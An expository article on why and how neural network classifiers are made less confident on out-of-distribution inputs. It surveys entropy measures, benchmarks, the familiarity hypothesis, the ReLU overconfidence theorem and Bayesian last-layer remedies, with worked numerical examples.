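# Why neural networks are made less confident on unfamiliar inputs, and what theory supports it

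## Predictive entropy, unfamiliar inputs and what a justification must show

A neural network classifier is a function, fitted to labelled examples, that takes an input such as a photograph and gives a probability for each class on a fixed list. A network fitted to pictures of cats and dogs still divides all its probability between "cat" and "dog" when shown an aeroplane, and may put nearly all of that probability on one of them. This matters when people act on the probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give the example of a medical diagnosis model that keeps returning confident answers on difficult cases instead of flagging them for a doctor.

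Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *OpenOOD v1.5* that researchers have published hundreds of papers on detecting inputs of unknown classes. Many of the methods flatten the predicted probabilities on inputs unlike the training data. The experimental results are often good, but Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that many of the practical methods still lack a rigorous theoretical motivation.

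### A softmax classifier in numbers

For each input the last layer of the network computes K real numbers z₁, …, z_K, one per class, called logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

These K probabilities are the *predictive distribution* for that input. Two numbers commonly summarise how spread out it is. *Softmax confidence*, or maximum softmax probability, is the largest p_k. *Predictive entropy* is

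H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k

which is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when all classes are equal.

With three classes and natural logarithms, the largest possible entropy is log 3, about 1.10. Logits of (3, 1, 0) give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the softmax confidence is 0.844 and the entropy is 0.52. Dividing every logit by five changes the probabilities to 0.451, 0.302 and 0.247. The top class stays the same, but the entropy rises to 1.07, close to the maximum.

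Softmax confidence and entropy can rank predictions differently. The prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0) is less certain than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) by softmax confidence, but more certain by entropy (0.69 against 0.95). In practice the choice seems to matter little for detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the prediction from the uniform distribution, which equals log K − H(p), and its detection results correlated highly with those from the maximum probability.

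Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the correct label y. This loss is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If 70% of inputs of some kind are cats and the rest dogs, predicting "cat" with probability 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.61, while predicting it with probability 0.9 gives 0.76. With enough data and a flexible enough network, this is a good reason to trust the probabilities on inputs like the training data. But training averages the loss only over the training inputs, so the loss doesn't directly constrain predictions elsewhere. Low confidence there has to come from something else, such as the architecture, the dynamics of training, extra data or an extra term in the loss.

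### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it does not. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) define the detection task using two distributions over images. Test images come from a mixture of the two, and a detector has to tell which one produced each image. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an OOD distribution puts its mass where the in-distribution density is arbitrarily small, as with car photographs compared with a dataset of labelled animals. This rules out overlap between the distributions, which would make it impossible for a detector that sees only the image to always identify its source.

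Inputs can differ from the training data in what they show or in how they look. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines *semantic shift* as the case where the test and training data share no classes. A system shown a bicycle for the first time faces this kind of shift. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of the images changes but the probability of each label given the image does not, as when familiar objects appear at night. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes.

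Standard benchmarks count only semantic shift as OOD. Zhang and colleagues and *COOkeD* (2025) class a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution, because the classifier should still label it a dog. Under this convention, a method that lowers confidence on every odd-looking picture is making errors.

*Near OOD* inputs resemble the training data and *far OOD* inputs do not. *COOkeD* describes near OOD data as differing from the training data only in meaning, and far OOD data as also differing substantially in appearance. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects as near OOD, and digits, textures and scenes as far OOD. Sorting by meaning was ambiguous for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so they grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them, and a test set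 there counts as far OOD partly because those detectors do well on it.

A detector rejects inputs whose uncertainty score, such as predictive entropy, is above a threshold. Papers often report two measures of its performance, AUROC and FPR95. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution input; guessing gives 50%. *FPR95* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

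A detector can have a high AUROC and a poor FPR95. Suppose 18 of 20 in-distribution inputs have entropy 0.1 and the other two have 0.9, while ten OOD inputs all have 0.5. AUROC is 18/20, or 90%. But to accept 19 of the 20 in-distribution inputs, the threshold must rise to 0.9, which also admits every OOD input, so FPR95 is 100%. Papers also differ in which class they count as positive. Liang and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as positive, which gives FPR95 as defined above. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, which leaves AUROC unchanged but makes the false positive rate the share of in-distribution inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

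### Two sources of entropy

A prediction can be spread across several labels because the label is unpredictable or because there is too little data to determine what the prediction should be. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is uncertainty about the label that would remain even if the true label probabilities were known. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a coin flip, for which 50/50 is the best forecast however many flips a model has seen. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about the true label probabilities themselves. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates both kinds with a network trained on handwritten digits, which should have aleatoric uncertainty about a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 and epistemic uncertainty about a picture of clothing.

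Separating the two takes more than one predictor. Let w stand for the parameters of a network, and suppose there is a distribution over plausible values of w given the training data. The predictive distribution is then the average of p(y | x, w) over w. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split its entropy as follows:

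H(average prediction) = average of H(p(y | x, w)) + I(y; w)

The first term on the right, the *expected entropy*, measures aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, the *mutual information* between label and parameters, measures epistemic uncertainty. It is the amount by which learning the label of x would, on average, reduce uncertainty about w. It is zero when every plausible setting of the parameters gives the same prediction, because the label then provides no information about them.

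Two members and two classes are enough to see the split at work.

| Member A | Member B | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The average prediction is the same in both rows, and so is its entropy, log 2. When the members all predict 50/50, they treat the outcome as random, like a coin toss, whereas more data could settle a confident disagreement between them. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) criticizes entropy as a sign of unfamiliarity because the average alone cannot distinguish these cases.

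A single network has one setting of the parameters, so its mutual information is zero and the formula counts all of its entropy as aleatoric, even when a digit classifier is shown a picture of clothing. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that entropy can still separate familiar from OOD inputs well when few of the familiar ones are ambiguous, as in curated datasets. Smith and Gal note that mutual information never exceeds predictive entropy, so if an ensemble's average prediction is confident, the epistemic uncertainty measured by that ensemble can't be large. The decomposition itself is disputed, and Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, doubt that its two parts separate cleanly in practice.

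### The main kinds of method

*Single-model methods* estimate uncertainty from one trained predictor. The simplest uses the softmax confidence of a classifier trained as usual. *Outlier exposure*, described in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), adds a second term to the loss, computed on an auxiliary set of outliers. This term is the cross-entropy between the prediction and the uniform distribution over classes. The auxiliary inputs are called *surrogate outliers* because they stand in for the unknown inputs that appear in deployment.

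Distance-aware networks base their uncertainty on how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal features. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists versions that measure the distance to the centre of each class and versions that use a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions, as the output layer. Random network distillation trains one network to copy the outputs of another with fixed random weights, and uses the copying error on a new input as a sign of novelty.

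Evidential networks output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over predictive distributions. Dirichlet distributions with parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both have a mean of one third per class, but the first spreads its mass over every possible set of class probabilities, while the second concentrates it near equal ones. Malinin and Gales's prior networks are evidential networks trained to output a spread-out distribution on OOD inputs and a concentrated one on familiar inputs whose classes overlap.

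Other methods combine several predictions. A *deep ensemble* averages the outputs of several networks trained separately from different random initial weights. A Bayesian neural network puts a prior distribution on the weights, updates it on the training data and averages predictions over the updated distribution. This calculation must be approximated for all but small networks.

### Three meanings of "justified"

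Someone who says one of these methods is justified may mean that it aims for the right output, that its mechanism should produce that output, or that evidence shows it has done so. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

The case for high entropy on an OOD input is weak under covariate shift, because the blurry dog still has a correct label. Under semantic shift no class on the list is correct, so there are no true probabilities over those classes, and a proper scoring rule supplies no target for the prediction. Malinin and Gales appeal instead to the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours any of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that doubt about which label applies differs from doubt about whether the input belongs to the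 training distribution. They found that networks were unusually uncertain about in-distribution ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply, and that uncertainty scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

A claim that a method produces high entropy is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs. Outlier exposure acts directly on predictions for the surrogate outliers and affects other inputs only through generalisation. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* reports that the effect carries over to unseen distributions. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with natural images as auxiliary outliers, and found better detection on most semantic-shift benchmarks but no improvement on handwritten digits. For Bayesian methods, the hope is that ensemble members agree near the training data and disagree away from it. Malinin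 and Gales warn that this is hard to guarantee in networks with tens of millions of parameters, because it depends on the prior and approximation chosen.

A good benchmark score doesn't show either, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and can be high while the predictions remain confident. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a digit classifier and got an AUROC of 90%, although the average softmax confidence on the noise was 91%. The detector worked because confidence on real digits was generally higher still, but the 91% would be badly misleading if read as a probability of being right.

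The opposite failure is a classifier that returns the uniform distribution for every input. It has maximal entropy on all OOD inputs, but its AUROC is 50%. Outlier exposure can fail differently. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Li and colleagues, it raised most of the detection scores, but accuracy on covariate-shifted images of known classes fell by over 10%. The method did what its loss rewards, but a confident, correct label was the better answer for those images.

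Plain softmax confidence is the most puzzling case because ordinary training is not designed to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Yet Pearce and colleagues reported in 2021 that it reached AUROCs of 75% to 99% at detecting such inputs across image datasets and architectures, and that modifications designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 1% to 5%. Theory therefore needs to explain why softmax confidence works so well without them.

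## Why ordinary training already lowers confidence on many unfamiliar inputs

Plain softmax confidence was close behind purpose-built methods in most of the published comparisons that Pearce and colleagues collected. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shown photographs of house numbers (SVHN), one comparison reported an AUROC of 90.6% for softmax confidence and 93.3% for a deep ensemble. Larger gains were rare, but a distance-aware network scored 95.5%, against 84.3% for softmax confidence, at telling pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) from handwritten digits (MNIST).

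Pearce and colleagues attribute the success of softmax confidence at detecting unfamiliar inputs to two side effects of ordinary training. The last layer spaces the classes evenly, which leaves a large region of low confidence between them. The earlier layers discard information that doesn't help separate the classes, which tends to send unfamiliar inputs into that region.

### How the last layer arranges the classes

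The layers before the last one turn an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector z. The last layer holds one weight vector w_k for each class k. The logit for class k is the dot product of w_k and z, plus a constant called the bias.

A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs flags an OOD input only if the network is less confident on it than on 95% of the training data. With two classes, the feature vectors with such low confidence lie in a slab around the decision boundary. The wider the slab, the more OOD inputs can fall inside it.

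Its size depends on the directions of the weight vectors. If K vectors of equal length are as far apart as possible, they sum to zero and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum then contains K terms with cosine 1 and K(K−1) terms with cosine c, so

K + K(K−1)c = 0, which gives c = −1/(K−1)

Three classes sit 120° apart, and ten classes about 96° apart. Pearce and colleagues prove that this arrangement minimises the cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights. The proof assumes that the classes are equally common, that the features of each class form a Gaussian cluster, that all cluster centres are equally far from the origin, and that there are at least K−1 features for K classes. Under a further assumption, the same arrangement also maximises the low-confidence region, or at least a linear approximation to it.

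Trained networks come fairly close to this ideal. Their biases are small, their weight vectors have similar lengths, and the angles between those vectors are close to the predicted values. The match is looser when there are many classes, because related classes such as dog breeds have weight vectors that point in similar directions.

To test whether the arrangement of the last-layer weights matters, Pearce and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on three classes of MNIST digits and used Fashion MNIST as the OOD data. They either froze the last-layer weights in various arrangements or left them free to train. Every version classified about 99.5% of the test digits correctly, but only the evenly spaced weights and the freely trained weights reached a high AUROC. This is good evidence that the arrangement has a causal effect on OOD detection, though only for three easy classes and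 one OOD dataset.

### Feature length as an inverse temperature

Leaving out the bias, the logit for class k is

w_k · z = ‖w_k‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_k

where ‖·‖ is the length, or norm, of a vector and θ_k is the angle between z and w_k. Shortening z to a fifth of its length divides every logit by five. Temperature scaling, a standard way to soften predictions, divides all the logits by a constant T, so the feature norm ‖z‖ acts as an inverse temperature. Pearce and colleagues prove that a shorter feature vector lowers the top probability whatever the arrangement of the weights.

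The table shows the effect of length and direction for three evenly spaced weight vectors of length 1.

| Length of z | Angle to nearest weight vector | Logits | Softmax confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0° | 4, −2, −2 | 0.995 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0° | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.691 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 60° | 2, 2, −4 | 0.499 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 90° | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 1.10 |

In the last row, z is at right angles to all three weight vectors. Real networks have many such directions, because K evenly spaced weight vectors span only K−1 dimensions. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 feature dimensions, and the weight vectors for ten classes would span only nine. A feature vector pointing in a random direction would have about 13% of its length in those nine dimensions, and the rest would have no effect on the prediction. Real features aren't random, but an input can produce a lot of activity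 without favouring any class.

With evenly spaced weights, turning z away from its nearest weight vector also lowers confidence. Pearce and colleagues prove this for two and three classes, and for large K by treating the weight vectors as perpendicular. The result can fail for other arrangements. With weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the feature vector (1, 0) points straight at the third class and gets a confidence of 0.665. Turning it to (0.9, −0.44) barely changes its length and moves it away from the third class, but confidence rises to 0.70 because the turn moves it even further from the first class. The filtering in the earlier layers therefore relies partly on the last layer's weight vectors being evenly spaced.

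They also offer a single formula as a mental model:

confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K−1) exp(−‖z‖ (1/(K−1) + max cos θ)))

It gets the direction of both effects right but can be far off on their size. It sets the cosine for every class except the top one to −1/(K−1), which is exact only when z points straight at a class. In the third row of the table, where z lies midway between two classes, it gives a confidence of 0.96 instead of 0.50.

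### Why unfamiliar inputs produce weak features

Even spacing would not help if OOD inputs produced long feature vectors aligned with one class. They usually should not, because training turns the later layers into detectors for patterns that separate the classes, and a detector responds most strongly when its pattern is present. An unfamiliar image contains few of these patterns, and rarely in the usual combinations. Pearce and colleagues found that both the feature norm and the largest cosine tended to be lower for OOD inputs in ResNet-18 networks trained on several small image datasets.

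They also trained a network on black-and-white digits of 9×9 pixels, drew 2²⁷ (about 134 million) random pixel patterns and looked at the ones on which the network was most confident. These were noisy but had visible traces of the digits. This supports the idea of a filter, although it doesn't show how confident the network was on the rest. In another experiment, adding layers improved OOD detection well after accuracy had stopped rising, which fits the idea that deeper layers detect fuller patterns.

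In two-dimensional illustrations, confidence often grows steadily away from the data. Pearce and colleagues argue that these examples mislead because two coordinates contain no features to extract, and because the obvious way to make an outlier is to magnify a training point. In networks with ReLU units, magnifying an input does magnify its features and raise confidence, but image pixels have a maximum value, so an image can be magnified only so far.

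*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) similarly proposes that logit-based detectors of new kinds of objects succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of novel ones. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activated about ten features above a fixed threshold, while images of the other four classes activated only about six.

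To find out which features were missing, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and then blurred the object in each picture, but not the background. Features whose activity fell must have depended on the object. They then examined 857 pictures of seven new kinds of object. In the picture with the lowest top logit, object features that normally raise the logit accounted for 6.2 of the 7.5 points lost through object-related features. Across all the pictures, these features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

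They used the largest logit as their score, but the explanation also applies to softmax confidence. In their networks, the weights on each feature summed to almost zero across the classes. An active feature therefore raises some logits and lowers others, while an inactive one leaves them close together. On the CIFAR-10 split, the two scores had similar AUROCs, 88.3% for the largest logit and 87.8% for softmax confidence.

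If the hypothesis is right and detection depends on missing features, hiding a known object should make it look novel. Blurring the known objects did reduce AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%. Richer features should improve detection, and training on 80 additional CIFAR-100 classes alongside ten known ones raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score ignored the additional classes. Dietterich and Guyer also expect a picture containing both a familiar and a novel object to escape detection, because the familiar object activates all the usual features.

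### Drift towards a constant prediction

When the features shrink towards zero, the biases determine the prediction. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) hypothesise that predictions move towards an *optimal constant solution* as inputs become less like the training data. This is the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For cross-entropy, it gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training labels.

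They tested it on eight image and text datasets, with convolutional networks and transformers and with three losses: cross-entropy, squared error and a Gaussian likelihood loss for predicting a number with a variance. To measure how far a test set had shifted, they trained a small model to distinguish it from the training data. The networks' predictions were generally closer to the constant on test sets that this model could distinguish more easily.

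With the Gaussian loss, the predicted variance grew as the inputs shifted, again towards the value in the optimal constant solution. This growth is evidence against the idea that the outputs simply shrink, although that idea could explain the cross-entropy results.

Kang and colleagues then examined the features inside networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As they rotated the images or added noise, more of each feature vector lay outside the directions the next layer's weights respond to, so the signal shrank from layer to layer. When they set the features at a late layer to zero, the remaining biases produced an output close to the optimal constant solution.

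Their theory covers the simpler case of deep ReLU networks without biases, trained on two classes by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In sufficiently deep and wide networks of this kind, each layer's weights come close to passing on only one direction. If an input's features have little component along that direction at any layer, the final output is small. The claim that this happens with OOD features is a hypothesis, though the measurements support it. A separate result covers networks with a bias in the last layer. This bias depends only on the labels of the training points nearest the decision boundary, so it reflects the overall class frequencies only if those points have a similar mix of labels.

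The constant isn't always uncertain. With two equally common classes it is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms, so in nats). If 90% of the training labels belong to one class, it is (0.9, 0.1), which has an entropy of only 0.33. A network that has fully reverted to this constant on an unfamiliar input gives the common class 90%. Measured by entropy, it is then more certain about that input than about a familiar one it scores 60/40, which has an entropy of 0.67. The proof by Pearce and colleagues assumes equally common classes, so it doesn't address this problem.

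The drift also affects inputs that still have a correct label, such as the noisy pictures of cars and rotated images of the digit 6 that Kang and colleagues tested. They show that the benefit of the drift depends on the loss, and do not treat flatter class probabilities as useful in themselves. In one task, an agent earned 1 point for a correct CIFAR-10 label, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. For a network trained to predict these rewards, the optimal constant prediction is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. Drifting towards these values leads the agent to abstain, and it abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier that picked the most likely class never abstained.

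Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. They write that they cannot yet say when, or how far, the drift is reliable.

### Extrapolation and feature overlap

Softmax confidence can fail on an OOD input in two main ways. The input's features z may lie far from the training features but in a region of high confidence (extrapolation), or they may coincide with the features of a familiar class (feature overlap). With feature overlap, no score computed from z can tell the inputs apart.

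Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets in turn and used the other four as OOD data. To estimate the damage from extrapolation and from overlap, they fitted a probability density to the training features and used low density, instead of entropy, as the uncertainty score. They attributed the resulting gain in AUROC to extrapolation and low confidence on ambiguous training images, and the errors that remained with density to overlap.

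| Training data | AUROC of entropy | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion MNIST | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but its density AUROC of 89.3% and its mean both imply 10.7.)

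On average, overlap did more harm than extrapolation, contrary to the usual view that networks fail by extrapolating. But extrapolation did more harm on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so this conclusion applies only to the three harder datasets. The method also counts any weakness in the density estimate as overlap.

Overlap can depend on a single class. When Pearce and colleagues included ankle boots among three clothing classes, the network consistently assigned handwritten digits to that class with high confidence. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* describes a similar effect among natural categories, the "familiarity trap", in which networks tend to mistake a new category for a known one it closely resembles, with high confidence.

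*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) examines inputs that contain something new, the opposite of the case in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024). It reports that detectors that rely only on familiar features consistently miss these inputs when the network's features capture the novelty poorly.

### Tests on newer and larger networks

Much of this evidence comes from small images and small networks, and later work has challenged the claim that OOD inputs have shorter feature vectors. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared feature norms in a range of ImageNet networks, with and without pretraining on other data. Photographs of unknown classes often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet photographs, though noise images tended to have short ones. Müller and Hein attribute the earlier finding mostly to heavily over-trained, simple networks.

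Longer features do not always produce higher confidence, because a long feature vector that points away from the next layer's weights can still give small logits. Kang and colleagues measured the signal after multiplication by those weights, so their measurement depends on direction as well as length. But where OOD features are longer, the inverse-temperature effect raises confidence and makes detection harder, so any fall in confidence has to come from the features' direction.

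The same work weakens the evidence from one of the familiarity hypothesis's successful predictions. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that the largest logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far z lies from the nearest class centre. On their CIFAR-10 split, the largest logit scored 88.3% and the distance 59.7%. Müller and Hein rescaled all feature vectors to the same length before computing the distance. This consistently improved the distance score across 44 ImageNet networks, and it then outperformed the other methods they compared. The Mahalanobis distance may therefore have done poorly in the 2022 test more because of the networks and the unscaled features than because logits are generally better.

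Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, accept that logits measure familiarity. Their reason is that a class has weights near zero on many features, so unexpected activity in those features hardly affects its logit. For one ImageNet class in a large vision model, the average logit was 8.96 for genuine members and 8.14 for the most confident unknown images assigned to it. Although these unknown images were deliberately chosen to be hard, a score that also compared the features with the class average separated the two groups better, at 0.65 against 0.37. They also find no consistent pattern in whether unknown inputs have longer or shorter feature vectors.

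The question is unsettled. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) still describes smaller features as the usual finding for unknown data. It also shows that, for methods trained with examples of unknown classes, results on small benchmarks do not predict results on large ones.

Outside image recognition, softmax confidence can be almost useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) trained a network to classify gas-sensor readings from an electronic nose, withholding one class at a time. Softmax confidence detected the withheld class with an AUROC of only 56.7%, where 50% is chance, because the network was almost as confident on that class as on the known ones.

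None of the theory rules out such a result. The theorems about the last layer give the confidence once the length and direction of z are known, but ordinary training does not control either for an input outside the training data. The theorems explain why confidence often falls across a dataset of unfamiliar images, provided the network has learned features that those images lack, but they do not guarantee that it falls for any particular image.

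## Why confidence grows far from the data, and which repairs are proved

Confidence often falls on unfamiliar images, but it can rise far from the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network assign nearly 100% confidence to one class. Researchers have since changed the network or its output and proved that the change removes or limits the problem. Most of these proofs concern inputs very far from the training data.

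### The theorem for ReLU networks

A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive. It then outputs that input unchanged, and otherwise outputs zero. For any fixed set of active units, the network only multiplies by matrices and adds constants, so the logits are an affine function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a. There are finitely many such sets, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. These properties also hold for networks with convolutions, skip connections and pooling.

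Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The point αx moves along a straight line away from the origin. It can't leave a region and return later, because a convex region would contain the whole stretch in between. Since there are finitely many regions, the point must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

α (v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

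where v_k is row k of V. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of all the others at a constant rate, so its softmax probability tends to 1. With two classes and a gap of 0.1α, confidence is 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100.

The theorem requires that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. If two rows were identical, the gap between those classes would stay fixed, and they could keep sharing the probability however far the input was scaled up. Hein and colleagues think this hardly ever happens in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway, and a violation in one region affects only the inputs that end up there. The theorem holds for "almost any" input, rather than every input, because two classes can also tie for the largest v_k · x, but the set of inputs where this happens has zero volume.

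In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extend the result to inputs where one feature grows while the others stay fixed, such as a patient record with one extreme measurement. They assume that V has no zero entries in the final region. To prove that the network becomes certain of one class, they also assume that the entries for the growing feature differ between classes. They then show that for a group of ReLU networks, such as a deep ensemble, predictive entropy and mutual information both approach fixed values as the feature grows.

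Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores can't reliably detect OOD inputs. But the theorem shows only that the score stops changing, and the value where it stops need not be low. For example, if three of five networks become certain of one class and two become certain of another, the average prediction is (0.6, 0.4). Its entropy is 0.67, all of it mutual information.

The proofs don't automatically cover smooth activation functions such as GELU, which many newer networks use in place of ReLU. Ulmer and Cinà left that case open. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network that diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other.

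### Why rescaling the softmax cannot help

In the two-class example, temperature scaling with a temperature of 5 reduces the logit gap from 0.1α to 0.02α, so confidence reaches 0.99995 at α = 500 instead of 100. Raising the temperature to any fixed value only increases the α at which confidence gets this high. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because inputs far from the data receive some of the highest confidence.

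The softmax is not to blame. Hein and colleagues compare ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the softmax gives a nearly uniform prediction. Hein and colleagues also prove how far the input must be for this to happen. With ten classes, γ = 1, and weights α_kl that differ by at most 100 in total between any two classes, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 once the input is more than 2.64 from the nearest training point. They left open the problem of finding a class of neural networks with the same property.

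### Training on noise with CEDA and ACET

In the meantime, they proposed two training methods. *Confidence enhancing data augmentation* (CEDA) adds noise images to the training data and penalises the log of the largest class probability on them. Half of the noise images are training images with shuffled pixels, and the other half are uniform random noise. All are then blurred and rescaled to full contrast. CEDA resembles outlier exposure but uses noise instead of real images.

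*Adversarial confidence enhanced training* (ACET) searches for the changes to each noise image that make the network most confident, and penalises that confidence. Each pixel can change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average softmax confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
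| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ACET lowers confidence on noise and on images of house numbers without reducing accuracy. But neither method changes confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs show different objects from the network's training images but are otherwise similar to them (near-OOD).

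The theorem still applies because the networks remain ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise images by increasing factors until confidence reached 99.9%. For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1 after ordinary training and 45.3 after ACET. For CIFAR-100, it was 9.9 after both kinds of training.

### Why the theorem and the benchmarks do not conflict

Softmax confidence detects OOD inputs fairly well on image benchmarks, even though confidence must rise far from the data. This is possible because "far" in the theorem means large input values, while "unfamiliar" in a benchmark means new content. Pixel values have a maximum, so multiplying a uniform noise image by 8.1 gives an array that is no longer an image. A photograph of an unknown object has the same range of pixel values as the training images and need not lie in one of the outermost regions.

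The drift towards a constant prediction that Kang and colleagues measured is also compatible with the theorem, because rotating an image or adding noise moves the input differently from magnifying it.

The limit on pixel values does not prevent overconfidence. Hein and colleagues clipped every pixel of the magnified noise images to the permitted range, producing valid images. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them, while the network trained with ACET was that confident on 3.4%. The ordinary network's overconfidence here does not follow from the theorem, which does not cover bounded inputs. The theorem applies most directly to data without a natural maximum, such as some sensor readings and laboratory values.

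### A Gaussian distribution over the weights

An ordinary network uses one value for each weight, as if training had determined it exactly. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the last-layer weights with a Gaussian distribution that has mean μ and covariance Σ. For two classes there is a single logit w · z, where z is the feature vector. Its mean is m = μ · z and its variance is s² = zᵀΣz. Averaging the prediction over the weights gives approximately

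confidence ≈ σ( |m| / √(1 + πs²/8) )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. This is known as the probit approximation.

Making the features ten times longer makes m and s ten times larger, so their ratio stays the same and the confidence levels off. If m and s both equal 0.1 times the scale, the expression in brackets approaches √(8/π), about 1.60, and confidence approaches 0.83. The exact average levels off at about 0.84, because at a large scale almost every sampled set of weights gives a near-certain prediction, but only 84% of them favour the same class.

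The theorem bounds the limit by σ(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)), where λ is the smallest variance that Σ gives to any direction in weight space. The bound is always below 1 but can be very close to it. With ‖μ‖ = 1, the bound is 0.83 if λ = 1 and 0.9999999 if λ = 0.01. A similar theorem covers a Gaussian over all the layers.

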